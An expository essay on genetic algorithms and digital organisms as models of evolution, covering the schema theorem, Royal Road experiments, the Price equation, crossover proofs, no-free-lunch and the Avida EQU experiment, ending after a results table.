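# Genetic algorithms as models of evolution: emergent capability and the evolution of evolvability

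## What a genetic algorithm is and what it keeps of evolution

A genetic algorithm is a computer program that searches for good solutions to a problem by keeping a population of candidate solutions, copying the better ones more often, and altering the copies at random. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, invented the method in the 1960s, modeling it on natural selection. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) lists uses in both engineering and science. The engineering uses include circuit layout and factory scheduling, and the scientific ones include models of immune systems, arms races between hosts and parasites, and the evolution of cooperation.

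The scientific use is harder to judge. A researcher can watch a population from its first random generation, see it evolve a complicated function that no programmer wrote, and ask whether its capacity to evolve, which biologists call evolvability, has also improved. How far the findings apply to living things depends on how much of evolution the program includes, which is less than its biological vocabulary suggests.

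### The terms and the loop

That vocabulary comes from genetics. The *genotype* is the heritable description that the program copies and mutates, very often a string of ones and zeros. The *phenotype* is what the genotype produces or does, and the *genotype–phenotype map* is the rule that determines which phenotype a genotype produces. In Mitchell's example, a robot has to get from the entrance of a room to its exit in at most 100 moves. Two bits encode each move: 00 is backward, 01 left, 10 forward and 11 right. The genotype is a string of 200 bits, and the phenotype is the robot's walk. *Fitness* in a genetic algorithm is the score that sets a candidate's chance of being copied. In this example, the closer the robot stops to the exit, the higher its fitness.

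The way the map numbers the moves affects which walks a single mutation can produce. Flipping one bit changes "forward" (10) to "backward" (00) or "right" (11), but changing it to "left" (01) takes two flips. Left is harder to reach than right only because of the numbering the programmer chose.

Three operations act on the strings. *Selection* picks parents, favouring high scores. *Crossover* makes offspring from parts of two parents' genotypes, and *mutation* flips single bits at random. Mitchell (1996), in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*, puts them together in a loop:

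1. Generate *n* random strings of equal length.
2. Score every string.
3. Draw two parents, with a probability that rises with their scores. The same string may come up more than once.
4. With a fixed probability (0.7 is typical), cut both parents at the same random point and swap the pieces. Otherwise copy the parents as they are.
5. Flip each bit of each offspring with a small probability, such as 0.001.
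6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are *n* offspring, replace the old population with them, and go back to step 2.

Each pass is called a generation, and a run usually takes 50 to 500 or more generations. Almost every step involves chance, so two runs on the same problem differ in detail, and researchers commonly report averages over many runs.

### One generation by hand

A trivial task shows what each operation contributes. It uses four strings of eight bits, each scored by its number of ones.

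| String | Genotype | Score | Chance of selection per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 00100100 | 2 | 1/8 |
| B | 01100110 | 4 | 1/4 |
| C | 01000111 | 4 | 1/4 |
| D | 11101110 | 6 | 3/8 |

The scores add up to 16, and each string's chance of being drawn as a parent is its score divided by that total. Programmers picture this as a roulette wheel on which D takes up three eighths of the rim. Over four draws, A is drawn 0.5 times on average, B and C once each, and D 1.5 times. The average score in the population is 4, while the average score of a drawn parent is 2 × 1/8 + 4 × 1/4 + 4 × 1/4 + 6 × 3/8 = 4.5. The expected gain from selection in this generation is therefore half a point, and it would be zero if all four strings had the same score.

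Suppose the first two draws give D and C, and the cut comes after the fifth bit. D splits into 11101 and 110, and C into 01000 and 111. Swapping the ends gives 11101111, which scores 7, and 01000110, which scores 3. The offspring have ten ones between them, as the parents did, and under this scoring rule crossover never changes the average score. Here it has left one string with more ones and the other with fewer, and the wider spread of scores gives the next round of selection more to act on.

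All four strings have a zero in the fourth position, so selection and crossover can never put a one there, but mutation can. If the fourth bit of 11101111 flips, the result is 11111111, the best possible string. At a mutation rate of 0.001, that flip happens in about one copy in a thousand. Flipping any of the other seven bits instead would lower the string's score.

Suppose the last two draws give D and B, which pass through without crossover or mutation. The new population scores 8, 3, 6 and 4, an average of 5.25. This result was partly luck, because the four draws had a probability of (5/8)⁴, about 15 per cent, of missing D altogether. In Mitchell's worked example, the best string is lost through a mutation, even though the average rises from 3 to 3.5. Many programmers guard against such losses by copying the best string unchanged into the next generation, which is called elitism.

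Biologists and programmers both describe such a search as movement over a *fitness landscape*, an idea the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in the early 1930s. The landscape assigns a fitness to every genotype, and genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours. Counting ones gives a landscape of 256 points, each with eight neighbours. It forms a single hill, because every string except 11111111 has at least one flip that raises its fitness. Harder problems have many local peaks, which are genotypes whose neighbours are all less fit, and a procedure that accepts only improvements stops at the first one it reaches. A population samples several regions at once, and crossover can produce offspring far from either parent. Holland explained the method's power through the patterns that strings share, which he called schemata (1\*\*0, for instance, fixes the two outer positions and leaves the inner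 two free).

### Holland's two aims

Holland had two aims in his book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, first published in 1975. The first was a general theory of adaptation, meant to apply wherever a population of agents improves under uncertainty, which he illustrated with examples from genetics, economics, game-playing and the central nervous system. The second was a search method that would bring the mechanisms of natural adaptation into computers. According to *Adaptive Computation*, a survey of Holland's legacy published after his death in 2015, the theory was his priority and the later engineering successes were a bonus.

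The same survey describes genetic algorithms as exploratory models. Researchers use them to test whether variation, heredity and unequal reproduction are enough, in principle, to produce a certain kind of result, not to make detailed predictions about particular species. A positive answer shows that the result can arise this way, but biological evidence is needed to show that it did in nature. Researchers still dispute how far real adaptive systems follow the principles of Holland's general theory.

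### Relatives of the genetic algorithm

Several people had similar ideas at about the same time. Mitchell concedes that no strict definition separates genetic algorithms from other evolutionary algorithms. They differ mostly in what the genotype is and where variation comes from.

*Evolution strategies* began in Germany in the 1960s with Ingo Rechenberg, who wanted to find good values for the continuous measurements of devices such as airfoils. The genotype is a list of real numbers, and mutation changes them slightly. Rechenberg's first version had a population of two, one parent and one mutated offspring, with no crossover. Holland, by contrast, blamed the poor results of the earliest evolutionary programs on their reliance on mutation instead of mating in his popular article *Genetic Algorithms*, and he regarded mutation chiefly as insurance against a population in which all strings have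 become alike. Yet evolution strategies grew into an active field of research largely on their own, which counts somewhat against the view that mating is indispensable.

In *genetic programming*, the genotype is a computer program. Holland pointed out that a random change to the text of a FORTRAN program usually breaks it. Genetic programming avoids this problem by writing each candidate as a tree of operations, as in the language Lisp, and crossing over by exchanging whole branches, so the result still runs. Each candidate's score comes from running it on test cases.

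In all these methods, a master routine reads the scores and does the copying. *Digital organisms* need no such routine because they are computer programs that copy themselves. They compete for space and processor time, and a program that fails to copy itself leaves no descendants.

### Avida

Much of the experimental work with digital organisms uses Avida, a software platform for research with self-replicating and evolving programs (Ofria, Bryson and Wilke, *Avida*, 2009). An Avida organism has a circular genome of simple computer instructions and a virtual processor that executes them one after another. Some instructions do arithmetic, some move the point of execution around the genome, and a few handle reproduction by reserving memory for an offspring, copying the genome into it and splitting the offspring off. The experimenter starts a run with an ancestor that can already reproduce.

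The copying instruction is designed to make errors. In the experiments in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, each genome had 100 instructions and each copied instruction had a 1 per cent chance of error, so an offspring carried one mutation on average. Other experiments use far lower rates. The offspring runs its own genome, including any errors, and passes those errors on if it can still reproduce.

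Organisms can gain an advantage by reading numbers from the environment and performing logic tasks on them, such as XOR (write a one wherever two binary numbers differ) or EQU (write a one wherever they agree). The environment checks whether their output matches a task. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) lists only one logical operation in the default instruction set, *nand*, which writes a zero only where both numbers have a one. Organisms must build every other logic function from it. An organism that performs a task gains *merit*, which determines how many instructions it may execute in each unit of Avida time. In one set of experiments in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria, 2019), performing XOR made an organism run 8 times as fast,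 and performing EQU made it run 32 times as fast.

Extra speed helps an organism only by shortening the time to its next offspring. Suppose a mutation lets an organism perform EQU, which makes it run 32 times as fast, but doubles the number of instructions it needs to copy itself. It then reproduces 32/2 = 16 times as fast as before. If the mutation also stops the organism from copying itself, it produces no offspring, whatever its merit. The lab book for Avida-ED, a version for teaching, defines fitness as the rate at which an organism produces offspring. Experimenters measure this rate by running the organism; they don't write it into the program as a score. Even when no tasks are rewarded, organisms that copy themselves in fewer steps tend to displace the rest.

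Canino-Koning and her colleagues conclude that Avida is an instance of evolution on an artificial substrate, not a simulation of it. That seems essentially right to me for heredity, variation and competition, which all actually happen in the machine. *Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms* sensibly describes an Avida population as adapting to a combination of an intrinsic criterion, self-reproduction, and an external landscape that the researcher provides. So fitness in Avida is measured, but it depends partly on rewards set by hand, such as the factor of 32 for EQU.

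### What the programmer fixes

The standard genetic algorithm keeps heredity, random variation and unequal reproduction. It fixes by hand four things that biology leaves free.

- The goal. The programmer writes the scoring rule, and it normally stays the same throughout a run. No one sets a goal for living things, and the fitness of an organism depends on the others around it, so the landscape shifts as the population moves. Mitchell calls the fixed landscape biologically unrealistic for this reason, and Holland remarked that biology has no such thing as a best individual.
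- The genome's format. A string of 200 bits remains a string of 200 bits, and each pair keeps its meaning. Natural genomes grow and shrink. Some Avida experiments allow this too: LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started from a genome of 15 instructions and after 250,000 generations found a median length of 36 in their largest populations. Holland saw the limitation early and gave a chapter of his book to the adaptation of codings.
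- The operators. The program applies the same crossover and the same mutation rate at every position, from the first generation to the last. In cells the copying and repair machinery is itself a product of genes. Some bacteria that cause disease carry unusually mutable stretches of DNA, which let their descendants switch traits quickly, and the gut bacterium *E. coli* has a repair system that works preferentially on the parts of the genome that code for proteins.
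- The population size. Each generation has *n* members because step 6 of the loop stops at *n*. Natural populations boom, crash and die out.

LaBar and Adami's results suggest that population size, which a programmer might choose for convenience, can change how much complexity evolves. Of their 100 Avida populations with ten members each, 47 went extinct because their genomes grew and accumulated harmful mutations until no offspring could survive. The surviving populations evolved a median of four logic functions, compared with one in populations of 10,000 and none in populations of 100.

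### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends the result to further units. Training means finding weights, also called parameters, that make the network's outputs close to the desired ones. The error is a single number that measures how far off they are. Researchers have evolved weights with genetic algorithms, but the usual method is *gradient descent*, which changes all parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error. For each weight *w*, the computer calculates the slope of the error *E*, written ∂*E*/∂*w*, and replaces *w* by *w* − η ∂*E*/∂*w*, where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. With a single weight *w* = 1 and an error of (*w* − 3)², the slope is 2(1 − 3) =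 −4, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.4 and the error falls from 4 to 2.56. In a large network, each step adjusts millions or billions of weights in this way at once. A genetic algorithm needs no slope, so it can work on bit strings, which have none. However, the program can tell that a mutation is helpful only after making it and scoring the result.

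## How selection combines partial solutions

A genetic algorithm scores whole strings, although often only some of a string's bits contribute to its score. When the program copies a high-scoring string, it copies the useless bits along with the useful ones. Holland proved that selection on whole strings nevertheless tends to make certain good partial patterns more common. He also hypothesized that crossover joins patterns from different parents into better wholes. But when he and two colleagues built a test problem where this should have helped, a very simple rival method beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten.

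### The schema theorem

Holland's schemata are partial patterns such as 1\*\*0, which matches the four strings 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. The *order* of a schema is the number of its fixed positions, here 2. Its *defining length* is the distance from the first fixed position to the last, here 3. Each position in a schema can be fixed at 1, fixed at 0 or free, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 schemata of length eight, and each eight-bit string matches 2⁸ = 256 of them. Scoring one string therefore gives a little evidence about 256 patterns at once, which Holland called implicit parallelism.

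The theorem concerns *m*, the number of strings in the population that match a given schema. The ratio *r* is the average fitness of these strings divided by the average fitness of the whole population. Three factors determine the theorem's lower bound on the expected number of matching strings in the next generation.

- Selection multiplies *m* by *r*. On the roulette wheel, the *m* matching strings together take up a share of *mr*/*n*, where *n* is the population size, so *n* draws give *mr* matching parents on average.
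- Crossover can break the pattern. A string of length *L* has *L* − 1 places for a cut, and *d* of them lie between the outermost fixed positions, where *d* is the defining length. With a crossover rate of *c*, the chance of a cut in that stretch is *cd*/(*L* − 1), so a share of at least 1 − *cd*/(*L* − 1) survives.
- Mutation can change a fixed bit. If each bit flips with probability *u*, all *k* fixed bits of a schema of order *k* escape with probability (1 − *u*)ᵏ.

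Multiplying the factors gives the schema theorem:

expected number of copies in the next generation ≥ *m* × *r* × [1 − *cd*/(*L* − 1)] × (1 − *u*)ᵏ

The schema theorem is an inequality because its right-hand side includes every possible loss but no gains. A cut through the pattern does no harm if the other parent supplies the missing bits. For example, a string that matches the schema 1\*1\*\*\*\*\* might cross with 01100000, which doesn't match. A cut after the first bit joins the matching string's first 1 to the other string's 1 in third place, so one offspring still matches. Crossover can also build the pattern from two parents that both lack it, such as 10000000 and 00100000, and mutation can complete a string that is one bit short.

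Suppose now that ten strings of length 8 match a schema of order 2 and are 20 per cent fitter than average, with a crossover rate of 0.7 and a mutation rate of 0.01 per bit. Selection raises the expected number of matching strings to 12. Of those that still match after crossover, 0.99² = 98 per cent will also match after mutation. The number that still match after crossover depends on the schema's defining length.

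| Schema | Defining length | Share sure to survive crossover | Guaranteed expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11\*\*\*\*\*\* | 1 | 0.9 | 10.6 |
| 1\*1\*\*\*\*\* | 2 | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1 | 7 | 0.3 | 3.5 |

All three schemata have the same fitness advantage, but the theorem guarantees growth only for the first. For the bound to exceed ten copies, matching strings would have to be about 28 per cent fitter than average with a defining length of 2, and 3.4 times as fit as average with a defining length of 7. The two longer schemata won't necessarily decline, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the expected number of copies, and the true number may well be higher.

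Textbooks often summarize the theorem as exponential growth for short, low-order schemata of above-average fitness, but such growth requires a constant advantage. At a constant 20 per cent, the first schema in the table would grow by at least 5.8 per cent a generation, from 10 copies to about 18 after ten generations. The advantage can't stay constant, because as matching strings spread, they raise the population's average towards their own, and *r* falls towards 1. The theorem also concerns averages over many possible draws, so in a small population a good schema with one or two copies can easily disappear by chance.

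### The building-block hypothesis

The formula has no term for the creation of strings better than those already present. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992) point out in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms* that crossover appears in it only as a cause of loss. A separate claim, the *building-block hypothesis*, is that crossover combines short, low-order schemata of high fitness into longer schemata of still higher fitness. If one parent has a good left half and another a good right half, a single cut in the middle can produce an offspring with both. Mutation would have to find the second half from scratch in a string that already had the first.

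The building block hypothesis requires a fitness landscape in which short patterns are good on average, whatever the other bits are, and remain good when combined. Researchers have constructed "deceptive" functions in which the best short patterns lead away from the best string. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) calls the hypothesis's assumptions about how fitness is distributed over genotypes unacceptably strong. The hypothesis also requires the population to hold different good patterns at the same time, and this requirement caused most of the trouble in the experiments.

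### The Royal Road experiments

Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a family of landscapes, named Royal Roads, to fit the building-block hypothesis as well as possible. The simplest, R1, uses strings of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones scores 8 points and any other block scores nothing. The string of 64 ones therefore scores 64, while a string with seven ones in every block scores 0. The building blocks are short, each one adds to the score, and they never conflict.

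Their first experiments used a richer function, which gave extra points for completed pairs of blocks, completed halves and the whole string. With a population of 128, the genetic algorithm took an average of 590 generations to find the optimum, compared with 1,022 without crossover. The difference appeared early, with the first completed pair of blocks turning up in generation 28 with crossover and generation 106 without it. A hill climber, a program that changes a single string step by step, never found the optimum in 50 runs of 256,000 evaluations each. Its best score was 38 per cent of the maximum.

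So far the results favoured the hypothesis. However, Mitchell and colleagues had expected the intermediate rewards for pairs and halves to act as stepping stones, and the genetic algorithm became faster when they removed those rewards, needing only 427 generations.

The next comparison, on R1, was much less kind to the genetic algorithm. Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, describe the three hill climbers that they tried:

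- Steepest-ascent hill climbing tests all 64 one-bit changes and makes the one that raises the score most. If none raises it, the program starts again from a new random string.
- Next-ascent hill climbing goes through the bits from left to right and accepts the first improvement it meets. It too starts again when it finds none.
- Random-mutation hill climbing flips one bit chosen at random and keeps the result if the score is equal or higher. It never starts again.

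In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest report 200 runs of each method. They counted evaluations of the scoring rule because these take up nearly all the computing time in most applications.

| Method | Mean evaluations to reach the optimum of R1 |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never reached it within 256,000 |
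| Next-ascent hill climbing | never reached it within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |

### Why the mutation climber won

The three climbers differ in what they do when no single change improves the score. This is the usual situation on R1, because a flip helps only if it completes a block that already has seven ones. Two of the climbers accept only improvements, so they stop there and discard the string. The random-mutation climber also accepts changes that leave the score the same, so it keeps altering the string at random until a block happens to fill with ones. From then on it rejects every mutation inside that block, since any such mutation would lower the score.

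A random walk takes about 301 evaluations to fill one block of eight. Once the climber has one block, an eighth of its mutations are wasted on that block, so the second takes about 301 × 8/7 ≈ 344 evaluations. The last takes about 301 × 8 ≈ 2,410, because only one mutation in eight falls in the unfilled block. The expected total for all eight blocks is 6,549 evaluations, reasonably close to the measured 6,179.

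The genetic algorithm should have avoided this waste, since different strings can acquire different blocks at the same time. Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealized version in which the desired blocks are specified in advance. It generates strings at random, keeps the first one that contains a block, and immediately crosses in every new block it finds. For *N* blocks it needs about *N* times fewer evaluations than the mutation climber, or roughly 700 evaluations on R1. The procedure can't be used in practice, because anyone who knew the blocks would already know the answer, but it shows how fast the search could be if implicit parallelism worked perfectly.

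In the real algorithm, *hitchhiking* prevents this. If one string completes the first two blocks but has mostly zeros in the third, its high score gives it many offspring, which inherit those zeros along with the completed blocks. Within a few generations, nearly all strings descend from it, and other strings that had completed or nearly completed the third block have died out. The population must then evolve that block again. Geneticists use the same word for harmless or harmful variants that spread because they sit near a favourable one on a chromosome.

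Hitchhiking also explains the puzzle of the intermediate rewards. In the richer function, a string with a completed pair of blocks scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, including a bonus of 16 for the pair, while a string with a single block scores 8. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland saw strings with a new pair spread quickly while other blocks became rarer and sometimes disappeared. Without the bonus, a string with the pair scores 16, so its descendants take over less completely and more of the other blocks survive.

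Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, modelled a genetic algorithm in which hitchhiking can't happen. Their model records only which of the eight blocks each string contains, and treats the bits of every missing block as freshly random in each generation. This version needed 18,432 evaluations on average, while an ordinary genetic algorithm with the same settings needed 64,490. So hitchhiking was responsible for most of the ordinary algorithm's evaluations, but even without it the genetic algorithm needed three times as many as the mutation climber.

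Howard and Sheppard attribute much of the rest to sampling error, the chance losses that occur in any small population. By their calculation, 128 strings that behaved like an infinitely large population would need only about 3,900 evaluations, fewer than the climber. A real population needed about 8,000 members to come close to that ideal in number of generations, and scoring 8,000 strings a generation adds more evaluations than it saves. The best compromise was about 500 strings, which took 33,041 evaluations.

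This last finding matters for genetic algorithms as models of evolution because counting evaluations assumes a computer that scores one string at a time, while a natural population tests all its members at once. Howard and Sheppard's ordinary genetic algorithm needed about 500 generations, while the climber, which is in effect a population of one, needed about 6,200 successive steps. R1 is strong evidence against the common belief that genetic algorithms beat hill climbing wherever good parts exist, but weaker evidence against the building-block hypothesis itself, since crossover did speed up the assembly of blocks in the first experiments.

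Mitchell, Holland and Forrest drew practical conclusions from the idealized version. Selection has to be strong enough to preserve a good block but slow enough to stop the first string that has it from taking over the population. Mutation has to maintain variety without destroying the blocks already found. The programmer must balance these conflicting demands. In a further test, they used 128-bit strings, a population of 500 and a scoring rule with much smaller differences between good and very good strings. The genetic algorithm found single blocks about as quickly as the mutation climber, completed pairs much faster, and reached groups of four about twice as often. Neither method completed the next level, groups of eight, within a million evaluations. The researchers called these results preliminary.

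### The Price equation

The schema theorem tracks one property of strings, namely whether they match a pattern. In 1970 George Price published an equation that does the same for any measurable property of the members of a population. Let *z* be the property, *w* the fitness of an individual, and Δ*z* the difference between an individual and the average of its offspring. A bar marks the population average. Then

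change in z̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + average of (*w* × Δ*z*)/w̄

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of the product of *w* and *z* minus the product of their averages. It is positive when fitter individuals tend to have more of the property. Frank, in *The Price equation*, describes the first term as an abstract expression of natural selection. The second term covers everything else, including changes in transmission from parent to offspring. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any population.

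The four strings from the hand-worked generation, with scores 2, 4, 4 and 6, give an example in which the property is the score itself. The average of the squared scores is (4 + 16 + 16 + 36)/4 = 18, and the square of the average is 16, so the covariance is 2. Dividing by the average fitness of 4 gives an expected gain from selection of 0.5, the same as before. The second term is zero for crossover, which leaves the average number of ones unchanged, and very small for mutation.

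Now let the property be 1 if a string matches \*11\*\*\*\*\* and 0 if it doesn't. Strings B and D match, with scores of 4 and 6. The average of score times membership is 10/4 = 2.5 and the product of the averages is 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the covariance is 0.5. Dividing this by the average score of 4 gives 0.125. Selection therefore raises the expected share of matching strings from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The first factor of the schema theorem gives the same answer, because two copies with an average score of 5, in a population averaging 4, become an expected 2.5 copies out of four. The losses to crossover and mutation belong in the second term of Price's equation.

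Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, showed that the schema theorem follows from Price's equation if one chooses membership of a schema as the property to measure and puts a lower bound on what transmission preserves. He argued that this choice of property prevents the theorem from explaining how well a genetic algorithm searches, because the frequency of a schema doesn't measure whether the algorithm produces strings better than those it already has.

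His example is a landscape with one good genotype, the needle, among others that are all equally poor, the hay. Suppose the population already contains the needle. The short patterns in it have above-average fitness, so they spread as the theorem requires. Yet when crossover puts those patterns into new strings, it mostly makes more hay. The theorem holds even though the search makes no progress. It would also hold if someone assigned the bit strings to solutions at random.

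Altenberg measured performance by a different property, whether an individual's fitness exceeds some high threshold. Price's equation then describes the upper end of the fitness distribution, where any progress must appear. The key quantity is the covariance between the fitness of two parents and the proportion of their offspring above the threshold. Schemata can spread without this covariance because their spread depends on another one, which is defined independently. Strong overall resemblance between parents and offspring isn't enough for progress either. If every offspring had exactly the average fitness of its parents, the correlation would be perfect, but no offspring would ever surpass the best string of the first generation. Such a population would lack evolvability, which Altenberg (1994) defined in *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* as the ability to produce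 variants fitter than any yet existing.

Schemata reappear when Altenberg applies the equation to crossover. Each cut divides a string into two complementary parts, and progress depends on whether pairs of fit parts tend to make very fit wholes. For eight-bit strings and a single cut, this involves only 508 of the 6,561 schemata, those that fix every position on one side of a cut. Altenberg regards this result as a quantitative form of the building-block hypothesis. It makes the hypothesis a condition that a landscape may or may not meet.

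Price's equation can't determine whether a given landscape meets this condition. *The Value of Price* argues that the equation describes evolutionary processes but does not by itself explain them, and Altenberg's use of the equation fits that view. The covariances have to come from the landscape and the operators that produce the offspring.

### Functions on which crossover provably helps

Doubts about the schema theorem leave open whether crossover is ever needed. Jansen and Wegener (2002), in *The Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, answered this with a proof. They used a function called Jump, in which the score rises with the number of ones until only *g* zeros remain. Scores are much lower in the gap between that point and the string of all ones. A population easily climbs to the edge of the gap but then has to cross it.

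Mutation must flip all *g* remaining zeros at once. With 100 bits, a gap of 4 and a mutation rate of 1/100, the chance of flipping exactly those four bits is about one in 260 million per attempt. Crossover is much more likely to succeed when two parents at the edge have their zeros in different places. The parents then differ in eight positions, and if the offspring inherits each bit from either parent with equal probability, it gets a one in all eight with probability (1/2)⁸, or one in 256.

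*Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) summarizes Jansen and Wegener's proof that, on strings of *n* bits with a gap of width *g*, ordinary mutation-only algorithms take time that grows as *n*ᵍ, while a genetic algorithm can take only 4ᵍ times some fixed power of *n*. When the gap widens slowly as the strings get longer, the advantage eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. However, the proof assumes a crossover rate far below what programmers use, so that mutation has time to scatter the zeros before crossover acts. For ordinary rates and no special measures to keep the population varied, later proofs guarantee an improvement of only about a factor of *n* over mutation alone.

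Other proofs concern functions closer to the original idea. *A building-block royal road where crossover is provably essential* (2007) presents a simple building-block function that a genetic algorithm with crossover solves in polynomial time, so the average time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *A Many-Objective Problem Where Crossover Is Provably Indispensable* extends the argument to searches with several goals at once. It shows that NSGA-III, a widely used algorithm, takes polynomial expected time with crossover on a specially constructed class of problems, and exponential time without it.

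These functions prove that crossover can be indispensable, but because they were designed to do so, they don't show how often it is. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that when crossover succeeds, the offspring spreads and usually makes the population more uniform, so the next crossover is less useful. This doesn't matter on Jump, where crossover has to succeed only once, at the very end, but in practice one would want it to help repeatedly. The genetic algorithm had this difficulty on R1, where each success removed some of the variety that the next one needed.

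As a simple remedy, Opris and Antipov propose regularly choosing the two most different strings in the population as parents. Under this rule, crossover helps maintain variety, whereas most earlier analyses assumed that it reduces variety or at best leaves it unchanged. Mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings further apart than any before, and crossover between distant parents creates more pairs at the same distance, so losing one string no longer undoes the gain. With a suitable population size, the expected time on Jump is at most of the order of *g*4ᵍ*n* log *n*. The best earlier bound for a comparable algorithm without special protection for variety contains the term *n*ᵍ⁻¹. For 100 bits and a gap of 6, these expressions are about 16 million and 10 billion.

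Both figures leave out constant factors. They are also upper limits, so the older algorithm may be faster than anyone has proved. The analysis covers only Jump, but the authors expect the mechanism to work on other functions because it doesn't depend on Jump's details.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

A mutation climber wins on R1 and crossover wins on Jump. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s that no search method wins on every problem. Their *no-free-lunch theorem* averages each method's performance over all possible ways of assigning scores to a finite set of genotypes, weighting each assignment equally. If no method tests the same genotype twice, all methods have the same average performance after any given number of tests.

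A case with only four genotypes, 00, 01, 10 and 11, shows why. Each scores either 0 or 1, so there are 16 possible landscapes. Whichever genotype a method tests first scores 1 in eight of them. In the other eight, whichever genotype it tests second scores 1 in four. The third test brings the first success in two landscapes and the fourth in one, and in the last landscape every genotype scores 0. No rule for choosing the next genotype can change these numbers, because across all 16 landscapes the scores already seen carry no information about the others. Even a rule that moves away from high scores does just as well.

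The theorem does rule out the claim that genetic algorithms, or any other method, are better than blind search on all problems taken together. Anyone defending a method has to say what kind of problem it is better on.

Some methods can still do better than others on the problems people actually have, and mutation and selection can still build adaptations. The theorem gives equal weight to all assignments of scores, and almost every landscape in that average is patternless. With eight-bit strings and scores from 0 to 8 there are 9²⁵⁶ landscapes, a number with 245 digits, and in nearly all of them a string's score doesn't help predict its neighbours' scores. In living things, however, a mutant usually resembles its parent closely, in fitness and in other respects. The theorem applies to a restricted set of landscapes only if shuffling the scores among the genotypes always gives another landscape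 in the set. The set of landscapes in which one-bit neighbours have similar scores fails this test, because shuffling can destroy the similarity.

Altenberg reached a compatible conclusion using Price's equation. He argued that a genetic algorithm can beat random search only if its way of producing offspring incorporates some knowledge of the fitness function, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. Single-point crossover builds in the assumption that bits that work together lie close together, which is true of R1. A block of eight adjacent bits has a defining length of 7 in a string with 63 possible cuts, so at a crossover rate of 0.7 a cut falls inside a given block about 8 per cent of the time. If each block were spread out, with one bit in every eighth position, the figure would rise to 62 per cent. The mutation climber would do exactly as well with either layout, because its mutations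 don't depend on the order of the bits.

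## How complex functions evolve from simpler ones

The mutation climber found the best string on R1 in about 6,000 evaluations, while blind guessing would need about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion. The climber is faster because it keeps each completed block while it searches for the next. Biologists call this *cumulative selection*, and it is the core of Darwin's explanation of complex organs such as the eye. R1, however, rewards each part of a solution that its designers specified in advance. It is harder to show that selection can build a function from parts that first evolved to do something else.

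### Cumulative and one-step selection

Suppose the target is a particular string of 32 bits. A random guess matches it with probability 2⁻³², so one-step search, which makes a fresh guess every time, needs 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion trials on average.

Now let a program start from a single random string, flip one randomly chosen bit per trial, and keep the change only if it makes that bit correct. A random string has about 16 wrong bits. When *k* bits are wrong, the chance of flipping one of them is *k*/32, so the next improvement takes 32/*k* trials on average. The expected total is

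32/16 + 32/15 + … + 32/1 = 32 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16) ≈ 108 trials

That is about 40 million times faster than one-step search, and the advantage grows with the length of the target. For a 64-bit target, one-step search needs 1.8 × 10¹⁹ trials, while cumulative selection needs about 260.

Selection doesn't have to reward every bit. If the score counts only completed blocks of eight, as on R1, the mutation climber needs about 2,500 trials to reach a 32-bit target. But it has to fill each block by chance, and the time this takes roughly doubles with every added bit. With one block of 32 bits, the climber would do no better than blind guessing.

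These calculations assume a score that measures progress towards a known target, which nature doesn't have. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, state more generally that natural selection sifts possibilities efficiently, provided that a series of variants, each fitter than the last, leads to the complex feature. Such variants are *stepping stones*, intermediate forms from which evolution can reach a later, more complex one.

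### The EQU experiment

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested this idea in Avida, where self-copying programs run faster if they perform logic tasks. The hardest of the nine tasks was EQU, which programs had to perform on two strings of 32 bits. An answer with 31 correct bits earned nothing, so until a program performed EQU perfectly, selection could reward it only for the other eight tasks.

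| Function | Writes a one where | Fewest *nand* operations needed | Reward (multiplies merit by) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | they differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | they agree | 5 | 32 |

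Each population started with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but performed none of the functions. Fifteen of its 50 instructions handled reproduction, and the other 35 did nothing. Its offspring carried 0.225 mutations on average, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest function. Each run lasted long enough for nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

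| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

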